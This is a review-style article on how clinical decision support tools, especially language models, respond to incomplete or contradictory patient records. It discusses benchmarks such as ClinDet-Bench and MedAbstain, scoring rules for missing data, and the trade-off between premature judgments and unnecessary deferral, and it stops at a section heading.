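# Abstention and deferral by clinical decision support tools when patient data are incomplete or contradictory

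## What a decision tool can do with an incomplete or contradictory record

A clinical decision support tool is software that uses a patient's data to advise a clinician or patient on diagnosis, risk or treatment. The simplest tools apply if-then rules. *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Bezemer, de Groot and colleagues, 2019) describes one rule that blocks a prescription for the diabetes drug metformin when the patient's kidneys work poorly, and another that suggests a breathing tube when the patient scores below 9 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Risk calculators turn a few measurements into a score or probability. Machine-learning models find patterns in past records or images and can, for instance, point a radiologist to something unexpected on a scan.

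The newest tools run on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and generate written replies to text. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested one in 16 clinics in Kenya. It automatically displayed recommendations in the electronic medical record while the clinician wrote notes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Other tools advise patients directly. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US regulator's guidance on which of these programs count as medical devices, also deals with software for patients and caregivers.

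Older tools, such as risk calculators, usually stop when an input is missing unless their designers have added a way to continue. According to *Methodological issues of the electronic health records' use*, a literature review, most prediction models cannot give a risk estimate in that case, which may keep clinicians from following guidelines. A language model has no required fields and will write a fluent paragraph from an incomplete record. *When silence is safer*, a review of research on language models in healthcare that withhold answers, attributes this to their design, because developers build them to reply to any prompt. Abstention therefore has to be added deliberately.

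### How facts go missing

Some facts are missing because nobody measured them. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* points out that how often clinicians measure something depends on how abnormal they expect it to be, so a gap can itself be informative. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* gives the example of white blood cell counts, which clinicians order less often for patients who are doing well. A tool might therefore treat a missing count as weak evidence that a patient is doing well. The same inference would be badly wrong for the people studied in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, where a missing cholesterol or blood sugar result probably reflects irregular contact with clinics and is little evidence of their risk.

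A patient who has not mentioned a symptom, such as chest pain, may not have it, or nobody may have asked. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) calls the skill of keeping both possibilities in mind "reasoning from silence."

In other cases, someone knew the fact but did not record it. Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, compared the allergy records of 223 patients in the hospital and primary care systems that serve one part of Madrid. In both systems, the severity of the reaction was unknown for more than 90% of patients. Presumably the patient or a doctor once knew whether the reaction was a rash or a collapse.

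Some facts are recorded but never reach the tool. American patients often use several health systems whose software does not connect, and vendors designed much of that software for billing. Even within one hospital, a tool may not read the part of the record that contains a fact. For five of the Madrid patients, the allergy appeared only in free-text notes, while allergy alerts use the structured list. A language model that reads the notes could in principle find it.

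How much data is missing depends on the item and the clinic, so quoting a single figure can mislead. *Overcoming Missing Data*, a review of models that predict cardiovascular risk in people with type 2 diabetes, found reported rates of missing data from under 1% to 97.81%.

### How records come to contradict themselves

A lot of contradiction starts with copying. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed about 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words repeated earlier documentation. Copied text can become wrong as the patient's condition changes, and clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted that they forget to update it. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) checked the copied text in 173 notes by doctors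 in training in one intensive care unit against test results, orders and the log of drugs given, and found at least one error in 149 notes (86%). One note listed the antipsychotic quetiapine as on hold while the log showed that the patient was still getting it. Another still recorded that the team was stopping the heart drug dobutamine, which they had since restarted. However, most of the 521 errors (61%) were omissions, so the rate of outright contradiction is a good deal lower than 86%. The study also relied on a single reviewer.

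Medication lists come to disagree because several people keep them. In *Discrepancies in prescribed medications*, Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues (2026) compared what older Dutch patients on many drugs reported taking with the lists of their general practitioner and their pharmacist. The three lists disagreed on 21.8% of the drugs, and on at least one drug for 71.9% of the patients. The data date from 2010 to 2012, and record systems have changed since. More recently, *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation*, a Jordanian study, found at least one unintended discrepancy for half of its elderly hospital patients.

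When a tool reads allergy records from two systems, a gap in one can become a contradiction. Of the 223 patients whom Bakor and Ramírez studied, 94 had an allergy entry only in the hospital system and 36 only in primary care. Another 88 had entries in both, but the entries differed entirely for 12 of them. The two systems therefore agreed, even in part, for at most 76 patients, about a third. The study included only patients with an allergy on file somewhere, so it gives no rate for patients in general. An entry in one system contradicts a blank in the other only if the blank means "no allergies". If it means that nobody asked, the recorded allergy is the only information available.

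Patients notice some of this themselves. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* reports that 590 of 1,655 patient comments on their own records concerned errors, omissions or disagreements, including a note about the wrong foot. This figure doesn't show what share of records have such problems, because only patients with something to say left comments. There seems to be no good overall figure. *Prevalence and types of errors in the electronic health record*, a 2025 protocol for a systematic review, still lists as its first question how often patients and professionals find record entries wrong or critically incomplete.

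### One patient, seven responses

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman comes to a clinic with a cough and a fever, and her X-ray suggests pneumonia. The clinician asks the tool whether to prescribe amoxicillin, a penicillin. Her hospital record lists a penicillin allergy without describing the reaction, but her general practitioner's record has the entry "no known drug allergies". Nobody has tested her kidney function for three years, and poor function can call for a lower dose because the kidneys clear amoxicillin from the body.

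The tool can *answer* by recommending either amoxicillin at the usual dose or a different antibiotic. In both cases, the clinician sees no sign of the problem in the record.

The tool can *answer with a stated assumption*. For example, it can recommend amoxicillin at the usual dose, assuming that the patient's kidneys work normally and that she has no penicillin allergy. This is better if the clinician reads the assumption and can check it.

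The tool can ask for the information it needs, such as whether the patient has ever taken penicillin and what happened, and wait for the reply before answering. Staff already use patients in this way. In *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS*, a focus group study, patients described serving as a double check on their own records. Some disliked this because they could not remember everything or did not know which details mattered.

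The tool can *report the contradiction* by showing both entries and their sources. It may then make a recommendation or stop there. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes a tool that compares a patient's statements with the medical record and flags disagreements. That tool gives a two-year-old medication list less weight than a recent one, but it does not discount allergy entries for age. Under that policy, the hospital's entry would count heavily against amoxicillin.

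The tool can *abstain*, which means it does not answer the question. The clinician learns only that the record does not settle whether amoxicillin is safe for the patient.

The tool can *defer*, which means that it abstains and passes the decision to a person, such as the clinic's pharmacist. Deferring differs little from abstaining when the user is the clinician who will decide anyway. The difference matters a great deal when the user is a patient at home, because if the tool only abstains, the case may never reach a professional.

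Finally, the tool can *escalate*, which means stating that a patient needs more urgent or more expert attention. If the woman is also newly confused and breathing 32 times a minute, the tool tells the clinician that she needs hospital care now. This is a judgment about her condition, and it can be wrong. The tool can escalate and still abstain on the antibiotic. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* also distinguishes between seeking the missing warning sign, deferring when information is insufficient, and escalating for dangerous diagnoses, and argues that standard tests rarely score any of them.

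A tool may also decline to answer because the request itself looks harmful, as when someone asks how much of a drug would kill a person. *When silence is safer* calls this safety-driven abstention and distinguishes it from uncertainty-driven abstention, in which the model withholds an answer because its confidence is low. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models generally, draws a similar line by treating human values separately from the query and the model. Only uncertainty-driven abstention is a response to the state of the record. A rough test is whether one more fact about the patient would change the response. The woman's kidney result would help to settle her dose, but no laboratory value would make the question about a lethal dose acceptable.

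### Premature judgment and unnecessary deferral

A premature judgment is a definite answer given when the conclusion depends on missing data. Bakor and Ramírez describe the kind of harm that can follow. A patient with an amoxicillin allergy received the drug by accident and went into anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction. The electronic record had no entry for the allergy, so no alert appeared when staff prescribed the drug or gave it. The software never displayed a message that amoxicillin was safe, but an allergy checker that treats an empty field as "no allergy" in effect gives that answer.

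Unnecessary deferral is the opposite error, in which the tool defers a decision that the available data already settle. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when the available facts are sufficient. It lists delayed treatment and needless testing as the harms of unnecessary deferral. In the invented case, the woman's age, confusion and breathing rate already mark her pneumonia as severe, whatever her kidney result. If the tool waits for that result before advising on hospital admission, it delays her treatment by hours with no benefit.

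Deferral can be a mistake too, but language models at present seem to err mostly by deciding too early. Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 (both since superseded), and found that they made premature judgments more often than they deferred unnecessarily. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites an experiment in which researchers cut a patient's history down to 20% of its content. The rate at which a model identified a decision as premature rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), researchers withheld the second half of the user's last message, and one model still produced a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression. The language model that judged the responses faulted the plan for not acknowledging that key information might be missing.

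This kind of evidence comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with reference answers, used to compare models. In a multiple-choice medical test such as MedQA, each item is a medical question, often about a described patient, with a few options, one of which counts as correct. A model's score is the share of items on which it picks that option.

A test of that form does not offer "cannot tell" as an answer or penalize guessing. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* notes that most medical benchmarks are examinations of this type, and *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, concludes that their scores reveal little about performance on incomplete or contradictory data. Researchers have therefore begun to change the questions. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*,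 Cocchieri (2026) hid the question itself, and the models still rarely abstained. For *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), researchers altered questions and offered an option to abstain. Annotators judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38 of 49 altered questions. A clinician could reasonably have answered the other 11.

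## When missing data leave a question open, and when they do not

The woman in the invented case has severe pneumonia whatever her kidney test shows. CURB-65, a common severity score, gives one point each for new confusion, raised urea in the blood (a sign of poor kidney function), fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. Three or more points mean severe pneumonia. She already has three, for her age, confusion and breathing rate, and a urea result could add a fourth but not take any away.

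The severity of the patient's illness can be determined without the missing items, because every possible value leads to the same conclusion. Whether she can take amoxicillin depends on her reaction to penicillin, which was not recorded, so that question remains open.

For a score that adds up points and compares the total with a threshold T, Watanabe and colleagues give an exact test. Add up the points for the items on record. Then give every missing item the fewest points it could contribute, which yields the lowest possible total, L. Give every missing item the most points it could contribute instead, which yields the highest possible total, H. The case then falls under one of these conditions:

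- L ≥ T: determinable, and the patient meets the criterion.
- H < T: determinable, and the patient does not meet it.
- L < T ≤ H: undeterminable.

CHADS2 is a convenient score for working this through because it is so short. It estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over count one point each, and a previous stroke or "mini-stroke" counts two. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Take three men whose records cover every item except whether they have ever had high blood pressure:

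- The first is 80 and has diabetes. His total is 2 or 3, so he is at high risk either way.
- The second is 80 and has no other risk factor. His total is 1 or 2, so the missing item decides the matter.
- The third is 60 and has no other risk factor. His total is 0 or 1, so he is not at high risk either way.

All three records have the same gap, but only the 80-year-old without diabetes needs someone to look into his blood pressure before the tool answers.

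Whether a missing value matters depends on the decision rule as much as on the record. CHADS2 is only an illustration here, and guidelines for atrial fibrillation have moved to longer successors such as CHA2DS2-VASc. That score also counts vascular disease, sex and an age of 65 to 74, and it gives two points for an age of 75 or over. With the same threshold of 2, the 80-year-old without diabetes reaches the threshold through his age alone, so his blood pressure no longer matters.

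### ClinDet-Bench

Watanabe and colleagues built ClinDet-Bench from 16 scores in official guidelines, including CHADS2, CURB-65 and the Apgar score for newborns. A physician wrote complete cases for each score, then removed facts step by step to create incomplete cases, some determinable and some undeterminable. The February 2026 preprint had 94 cases. The version published in July had 188, of which 64 were complete, 60 were incomplete but determinable, and 64 were undeterminable.

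Each of eight models first had to explain the scores, then read a case and choose "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". The models explained between 69% and 100% of the scores correctly. The main results for each model cover only the scores it explained correctly, so wrong answers are unlikely to be due to ignorance of the scoring rules.

The researchers used three prompts. In the plain prompt, they asked only for the judgment. In another, they told the model to think step by step. In the cautious prompt, they kept that instruction, pleaded with the model to choose "Unable to determine" when unsure, and warned that after a mistake "I will be imprisoned and fined for creating a subpar QA system". The table gives the share of correct judgments in the published version.

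| Model | Plain: complete | Plain: determinable | Plain: undeterminable | Cautious: determinable | Cautious: undeterminable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| o3-pro | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
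| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

With complete information, the models were rarely wrong. On the 56 undeterminable cases, GPT-5.2 with the plain prompt was right on 5 and made a premature judgment on the other 51. Its figures in the preprint were similar: 0.93 on complete, 0.85 on determinable and 0.11 on undeterminable cases.

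Most of the errors had the same cause. A physician read the models' reasoning under the step-by-step prompt and sorted the mistakes. In the preprint, 102 of 125 came from assuming a value for a missing item. In the published version it was 186 of 245, or 76%. (The accuracy tables there imply about 275 errors under that prompt, so the sorting may have missed some.)

One of these mistakes concerned a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The Glasgow-Imrie score has eight items, and three or more points indicate a severe attack. The four items on record gave him no points, and the blood tests for the other four were missing, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro noted the missing results and calculated that at least three of the four would have to be abnormal for him to reach the threshold. It classed this as unlikely, given the normal results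 on record, and answered "Not met".

GPT-5.2 made the opposite error, abstaining when the missing value could not change the answer. A newborn had seven Apgar points on record and no score for muscle tone, which could only have added points. A total of 7 or more counts as normal, but the model answered "Unable to determine" because it could not compute the exact total.

Undeterminable cases were harder to recognize when the score had more items. With the step-by-step prompt, accuracy on these cases was 0.59 for scores with up to five items and 0.32 for scores with more. Asking a model to check its own answer in a separate session did not help. GPT-5.2 approved 40 of its 56 plain-prompt answers on undeterminable cases, and 2 of those 40 were correct.

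### Is there a trade-off?

The cautious prompt reduced premature judgments. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised accuracy on undeterminable cases for all eight models in the preprint and for seven of the eight in the published version. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.57 on the preprint's smaller set, but only from 0.09 to 0.30 on the published version's larger set, where the step-by-step prompt without the threat of prison did slightly better (0.38).

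Watanabe and colleagues argue that models that do well on undeterminable cases tend to do badly on determinable ones. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from -1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The correlation was -0.45 in the preprint (p = 0.027). With twice as many cases, it weakened to -0.35 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.097). They nevertheless conclude in the published paper that reducing premature judgments "inevitably" increases unnecessary deferral.

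This conclusion seems too strong. The correlation is based on 24 points, three from each of eight models, and points from the same model are not independent. In the published results, the cautious prompt lowered accuracy on determinable cases for only two models, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick.

An appendix to the same paper contains better evidence that a model can avoid both errors. Watanabe and colleagues gave the models the rule itself, with instructions to compute the lowest and highest totals and compare them with the threshold. They also included three worked examples using CHA2DS2-VASc, which is not one of the 16 scores. Accuracy on undeterminable cases then ranged from 0.88 to 0.98, and GPT-5.2's rose from 0.09 to 0.96. Accuracy on determinable cases ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, and five of the eight models did better on these than with the plain prompt. However, there were a few more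 needless "Unable to determine" answers on complete cases.

The researchers do not regard this as a solution, since writing such a prompt takes expertise that a patient or trainee may lack. That objection is valid for someone typing questions into a chatbot, but it matters less for a clinical decision support tool, because the developer can build in the procedure once for every user. A developer could also have ordinary code do the arithmetic and use the language model only to identify which items the notes contain, though ClinDet-Bench did not test this.

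All eight models have since been superseded, and reasoning settings strongly affect results. In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of cases, one determinable and one undeterminable. GPT-5.5 picked the wrong case as determinable in 34% of pairs without reasoning and 2% at its highest reasoning setting. They also point out a flaw in ClinDet-Bench. The undeterminable cases tend to contain fewer facts because the physician made the cases by removing facts, so a model could do fairly well by looking at how much information it had.

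The researchers tested no clinicians for comparison. They reasoned that the task is deterministic and put human accuracy at a theoretical 100%, though a doctor at the end of a night shift would probably score somewhat lower.

### Does every gap call for abstention?

In ClinDet-Bench, Watanabe and colleagues also object that earlier benchmarks, including MedAbstain (the altered questions from *Knowing When to Abstain*), largely assume that a tool must abstain whenever information is missing. A tool that abstained at every gap would get top marks on such a test but would be close to useless in a clinic, where almost every record lacks something.

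The preprint states that earlier benchmarks assume missing information should lead to abstention. The published paper makes a milder objection, that these benchmarks contain too few cases in which abstaining would be wrong. The milder objection is easier to defend and is still sufficient, because a test without cases that can be decided despite missing data cannot detect unnecessary deferral.

It is unclear how far this rule applies beyond scores, because it needs a fixed list of items, points for each and a threshold, and few diagnoses have these. No total score can settle whether a man with fatigue and weight loss has cancer. Doctors weigh the findings, and two good doctors may disagree about whether they have enough information to decide. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that their results extend to diagnostic reasoning.

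Without a threshold, researchers have to define a premature answer differently. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in 50 synthetic diagnostic cases. They counted a decision as premature and unsafe if the model gave a wrong diagnosis before seeing all the evidence, so a correct guess from a quarter of the evidence did not count as premature and unsafe. In ClinDet-Bench, by contrast, a definite answer to an undeterminable case is an error even if the missing fact would have confirmed it.

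Yang and Wu's definition also cannot show whether a model asked for more information when it already had enough. Even with all the evidence revealed, the three models disagreed on whether to diagnose, ask or defer in 37 of the 50 cases. Some of them were presumably too cautious or too hasty, but the test has no independent standard for when the evidence is sufficient.

Where a threshold does exist, it is often a convention. The 80-year-old without diabetes is an undeterminable case because his total is either 1 or 2, but his risk of stroke does not jump at the threshold a committee chose. If doctors would treat him much the same at either total, the missing data matter less than the label "undeterminable" suggests.

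"Every possible value" is another weak point, because taken literally it includes absurd values, such as a body weight of 400 kilograms. It can also include impossible combinations. If a patient's age is missing, a poorly written program could add the CHA2DS2-VASc points for being 65 to 74 to those for being 75 or over. A range that is too wide makes the tool abstain on cases that any clinician would consider settled.

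Researchers in probabilistic reasoning have a graded alternative, the same-decision probability. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) describes it as the probability that a decision based on the known facts would stay the same if the unknown facts became known. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all combinations of missing values that would leave the decision unchanged. A determinable case has a same-decision probability of 1. Absurd values have almost no effect on the result because they are so improbable.

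For the man with pancreatitis, Gemini 3 Pro's answer would be wrong only if at least three of his four missing tests were abnormal. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of being abnormal, independently of the others. The chance of three or more abnormal results is then 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴, or about 0.4%, so the same-decision probability is about 99.6%. If each test has a 30% chance of being abnormal, the same-decision probability falls to about 92%. These chances are invented, and in a very sick patient several tests tend to be abnormal together, which would lower the same-decision probability.

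So Gemini 3 Pro's answer was wrong under the test's rule, but it might have been a reasonable guess, depending on probabilities that the answer did not include and on the harm of overlooking severe pancreatitis. The missing items were ordinary blood tests, so advice to order them would probably have been better anyway.

Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, proposed the same-decision probability as a rule for when to stop gathering information and commit to a decision. *Same-Decision Probability*, a later conference paper, shows how the measure changes when the threshold moves, which helps a little when the threshold is arbitrary. The range rule needs only the scoring sheet, but this measure also requires probabilities for the missing items, and these may be poor for exactly the patients whom clinics seldom measure.

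### What ordinary risk calculators do

Designers of risk calculators had to handle missing inputs long before anyone used a language model in a clinic. They mostly settled on fixed rules, and none of the rules below depends on whether the missing value could change the conclusion.

PREDICT v3, which estimates survival in early breast cancer, gives no estimate when a mandatory input is missing. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* reports that missing inputs could affect 23.8% to 25.8% of one trial dataset. The machine-learning models in the same study still produced estimates for such patients, although the best single model performed worse on them. Refusing every incomplete case makes the gap clear, but it also withholds estimates when the missing value could not change the decision. If a doctor wants to know only whether a patient's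 expected benefit from chemotherapy exceeds some level, the developer could have the calculator try the most and least favourable values for the missing input and refuse only when the two results fall on different sides of that level.

Others treat a missing value as normal. Intensive care units use the SOFA score, which gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points depending on how badly it is failing. *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* describes software that, when relating scores to mortality, reuses a component's last value for 24 hours and then assumes the component is normal. The revised score, SOFA-2, has written rules for missing data. According to *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress*, users may assume a normal Glasgow Coma Scale score when none is recorded. They may also use a reading from a skin sensor in place of the oxygen level from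 an arterial blood sample, which differs from assuming a normal value because the reading is a related measurement of the same patient.

Assuming that a missing value is normal can change a diagnosis. Under the 2016 definition, a patient with an infection has sepsis when the SOFA total rises by at least two points. Liver dysfunction alone can raise the total that much, but only if someone measures blood bilirubin, which SOFA uses to score the liver. In *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, liver data were missing for 27.7% of patients on their first day in intensive care.

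The crude rule worked better there than multiple imputation, a more sophisticated method that fills each gap several times with values predicted from the other data and pools the results. With multiple imputation, the scores were worse at separating patients who died within 30 days from survivors. A likely reason is that a missing bilirubin result, like a missing white blood cell count, is weak evidence that the patient is doing well. The crude rule still does little to protect a patient whose liver trouble nobody suspected.

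A different approach is to fill in an average. *Development and external validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of deaths among patients with sepsis and liver injury, filled gaps in other datasets with the median of each measurement in the training data. The model therefore scores a patient with a missing result as if that result were typical of the patients in the training data. This will understate the risk of someone far sicker than those patients and overstate the risk of someone healthier.

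Finally, designers can use a smaller model that leaves the item out. The same study had no measurements for the respiratory part of SOFA, so the researchers calculated a version from the other five parts, with one point for each failing organ. Its total runs from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 24, and thresholds from the full score do not apply. A patient with only lung failure gets 0 points.

Comparisons between scores are also less reliable when the available data differ. Kuzukıran Kocataş (2026), in *SOFA-2 reclassification*, criticized a large study of how patients' scores change under SOFA-2. For one version of the score, all the respiratory data were missing in 40,576 admissions (30.2%). Some of the apparent changes may therefore reflect which data were recorded rather than differences in how the two versions score organ function.

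The three men with atrial fibrillation show how the choice of rule affects the advice. For the rule that uses the average, suppose most patients in the development data had high blood pressure, so the median value is "yes".

| Rule for the missing blood pressure item | Age 80, diabetes | Age 80, no other factor | Age 60, no other factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to calculate | No answer | No answer | No answer |
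| Treat as normal | 2, high risk | 1, not high risk | 0, not high risk |
| Fill in the median | 3, high risk | 2, high risk | 1, not high risk |
| Leave the item out, same threshold | 2, high risk | 1, not high risk | 0, not high risk |
| Compare lowest and highest totals | 2 to 3, high risk | 1 to 2, abstain or ask | 0 to 1, not high risk |

Refusing to answer when an item is missing produces an unnecessary deferral for two of the three men. For those two, the rules that supply a value all give the same result, because no value of the missing item could change it. The rules give different results only for the 80-year-old without diabetes, where each result is a premature judgment and is not flagged as one.

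Treating a missing item as normal is standard practice for SOFA, and it closely resembles the mistake that ClinDet-Bench found most often in language models. It is easier to defend in SOFA because the rule is written down and applies to every patient alike, and researchers have checked it against patient deaths. A language model may assume a normal value for one patient and abstain on the next, and a user who sees only the final answer cannot tell what it assumed.

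Developers of published prediction models state rules for missing data less often than they should. *Risk prediction models for sarcopenia in elderly people*, a review of 70 models that predict age-related muscle loss, found that 41.4% had no stated method for missing data and that the developers of another 42.9% excluded people with incomplete records. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* found the same kind of exclusion in 30 of 62 studies, while 6 filled in missing values with a mean, median or most common value. These figures describe how developers handled the data used to build their models, and a finished tool may follow a different rule at the bedside. But a developer who excluded every incomplete record has no evidence of how well the model works for patients with missing data.

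## How tests score abstention on unanswerable questions

Most questions a clinician might ask a tool have no scoring sheet, so arithmetic cannot show whether the patient's record contains enough information to answer them. To test abstention on such questions, researchers usually write or edit questions until they believe nobody could answer them from the material given. They then count abstention as the correct response, which is the abstain-on-unanswerable rule.

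Researchers differ in how they make a question unanswerable, whether they tell the model that it may abstain, which words they count as abstaining, and how many points they give each response. Any of these choices can change the same model's score considerably.

### The word "unknown"

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) gave language models a passage and a question, told them to use only the passage, and added: "If there is no information available from the context, the answer should be 'unknown'." They took the questions from ten reading-comprehension datasets and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite each passage so that it no longer supported the answer. For example, one question is whether more commuters in Dallas carpooled or used public transport in 2009, but the passage has figures only for 2015. Human annotators checked the roughly 2,400 items, with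 agreement above 98%.

Under this instruction, a model gets no credit for a correct answer that isn't in the passage. That suits facts about a patient, since a model can't learn from training what happened when the woman with pneumonia last took penicillin. It suits general medical knowledge less well, because "unknown" is little help to a clinician who asks for the usual adult dose of amoxicillin, even if the passage omits it.

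None of the 18 models is current, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 62.1%, followed by GPT-4o at 59.7%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 13.4%. The differences between question sources are more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "unknown" on 83.2% of items from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, but on only 22.8% of items from SearchQA, whose passages come from a search engine. Asking the models to explain their reasoning raised scores, but the best was only 71.8%.

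Ming and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it contained certain words. Strict matching accepts only "unknown", while lenient matching also accepts "no answer", "no information", "unclear" and "not". The table applies both methods to invented replies to the question of whether amoxicillin is safe for the woman with pneumonia.

| Reply | Strict matching | Lenient matching | Does the reply abstain? |
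|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown." | Abstention | Abstention | Yes |
| "The record does not settle this." | Answer | Abstention | Yes |
| "Her record leaves this open." | Answer | Answer | Yes |
| "No, she should not take amoxicillin." | Answer | Abstention | No |
| "Yes, although her kidney function is unknown." | Abstention | Abstention | No |

Lenient matching gives credit to a model that abstains in its own words. But a program that treats "not" as a sign of abstention will also count a firm warning against a drug as an abstention, and in medicine a warning is often the whole answer. Simple programs look for those three letters anywhere in the reply, so they also count "Another antibiotic would be safer" as an abstention, because "Another" contains "not".

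Lenient matching raised the strongest models' scores by less than a point. It affected weak models more. Phi-3-medium, a fairly small model from Microsoft, went from 7.4% to 25.3% and overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo, which reached 15.4%. Phi-3-medium may have abstained in its own words, or it may have given wrong answers that contained "not", and the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

The prompt also specified "the exact answer", which presumably kept most replies short. A clinical decision support tool may write several paragraphs, and almost any paragraph about a patient contains the word "not". Lenient matching would therefore be a poor way to score such a tool, even though it distorted the leading scores only slightly here.

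### Removing the key fact

Multiple-choice tests include abstaining as an option, so the scoring program only has to read a letter instead of interpreting the wording of an answer. *Knowing When to Abstain* describes MedAbstain, a benchmark built from 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one whose loss would make the correct answer hardest to work out, and rewrote the question without it.

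Each question then comes in four versions, with the key fact kept or removed and with or without an added option to abstain. The prompt doesn't mention abstaining. It states that only one option is correct and tells the model to "make your best effort and select the correct answer". The model therefore has to infer from the list of options that it may abstain, even though the instruction suggests the opposite.

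The table shows how often some of the models abstained on MedQA questions when the researchers did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. In the last two columns, the prompt also included four worked examples.

| Model | Intact, no examples | Stripped, no examples | Intact, with examples | Stripped, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.9% | 39.0% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.1% | 16.6% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
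| Qwen3-4B | 8.6% | 12.6% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6% | 13.2% | 6.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.2% | 27.9% | 1.3% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 48.9% | 12.5% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| Phi-4 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model can abstain only if the test adds an option to do so. With that option, Qwen3-14B abstained on 22.2% of intact questions, and removing the key fact raised the rate by only 5.7 percentage points. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, abstained on 39.0% of questions with the key fact removed but slightly more often on intact ones, so the 39.0% alone is not evidence of caution.

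The researchers found a similar pattern in the models' uncertainty, which they measured with conformal prediction, a statistical method that lists the options a model cannot rule out. Qwen3-14B's list averaged 2.9 options on ordinary questions, 3.4 when the key fact was missing, and 4.4 when the question was intact but offered the option to abstain. Part of that last increase may be mechanical, because an extra option allows a longer list. GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the study, also showed the reverse pattern. Its list grew from 1.9 to 2.7 options when a fact was missing and only to 2.0 with the added option. For most of the models, the added option had a larger effect than the missing fact.

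Worked examples widened Qwen3-8B's gap between intact and stripped questions from 5.6 points to 22.8, but the examples differed between the two conditions. Abstaining was never the correct answer in the examples for intact questions, while the examples for stripped questions came from a pool in which it was correct a quarter of the time. The models may therefore have learned from the examples whether abstaining was ever correct, without getting better at detecting missing patient information.

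The reported results show no abstentions by the four GPT models in any setting, on either dataset. This looks suspicious because the accuracy of GPT-4.1 nano fell from 54.0% to 41.0% when the researchers added the abstention option to intact MedQA questions, although the model reportedly never chose that option. Rearranging the options may have confused it, but the program may also have recorded the GPT models' choices incorrectly.

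Removing a fact is the method here that most closely resembles having a patient with missing data, but the remaining facts may still settle the question. GPT-4.1-mini chose which fact to delete, and nobody checked every item to see whether the answer still followed, a check Watanabe and colleagues could make for their scores. Annotators thought a clinician could reasonably have answered about a fifth of the stripped questions they reviewed. GPT-4.1 picked the original answer for 69.1% of all stripped questions when it had no option to abstain, down from 82.1% on intact ones. Blind guessing among five options would give 20%. Exam writers often include several clues to the same diagnosis, and the answer options narrow the possibilities further. Some models may also have seen the original questions in training.

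### Removing the correct option

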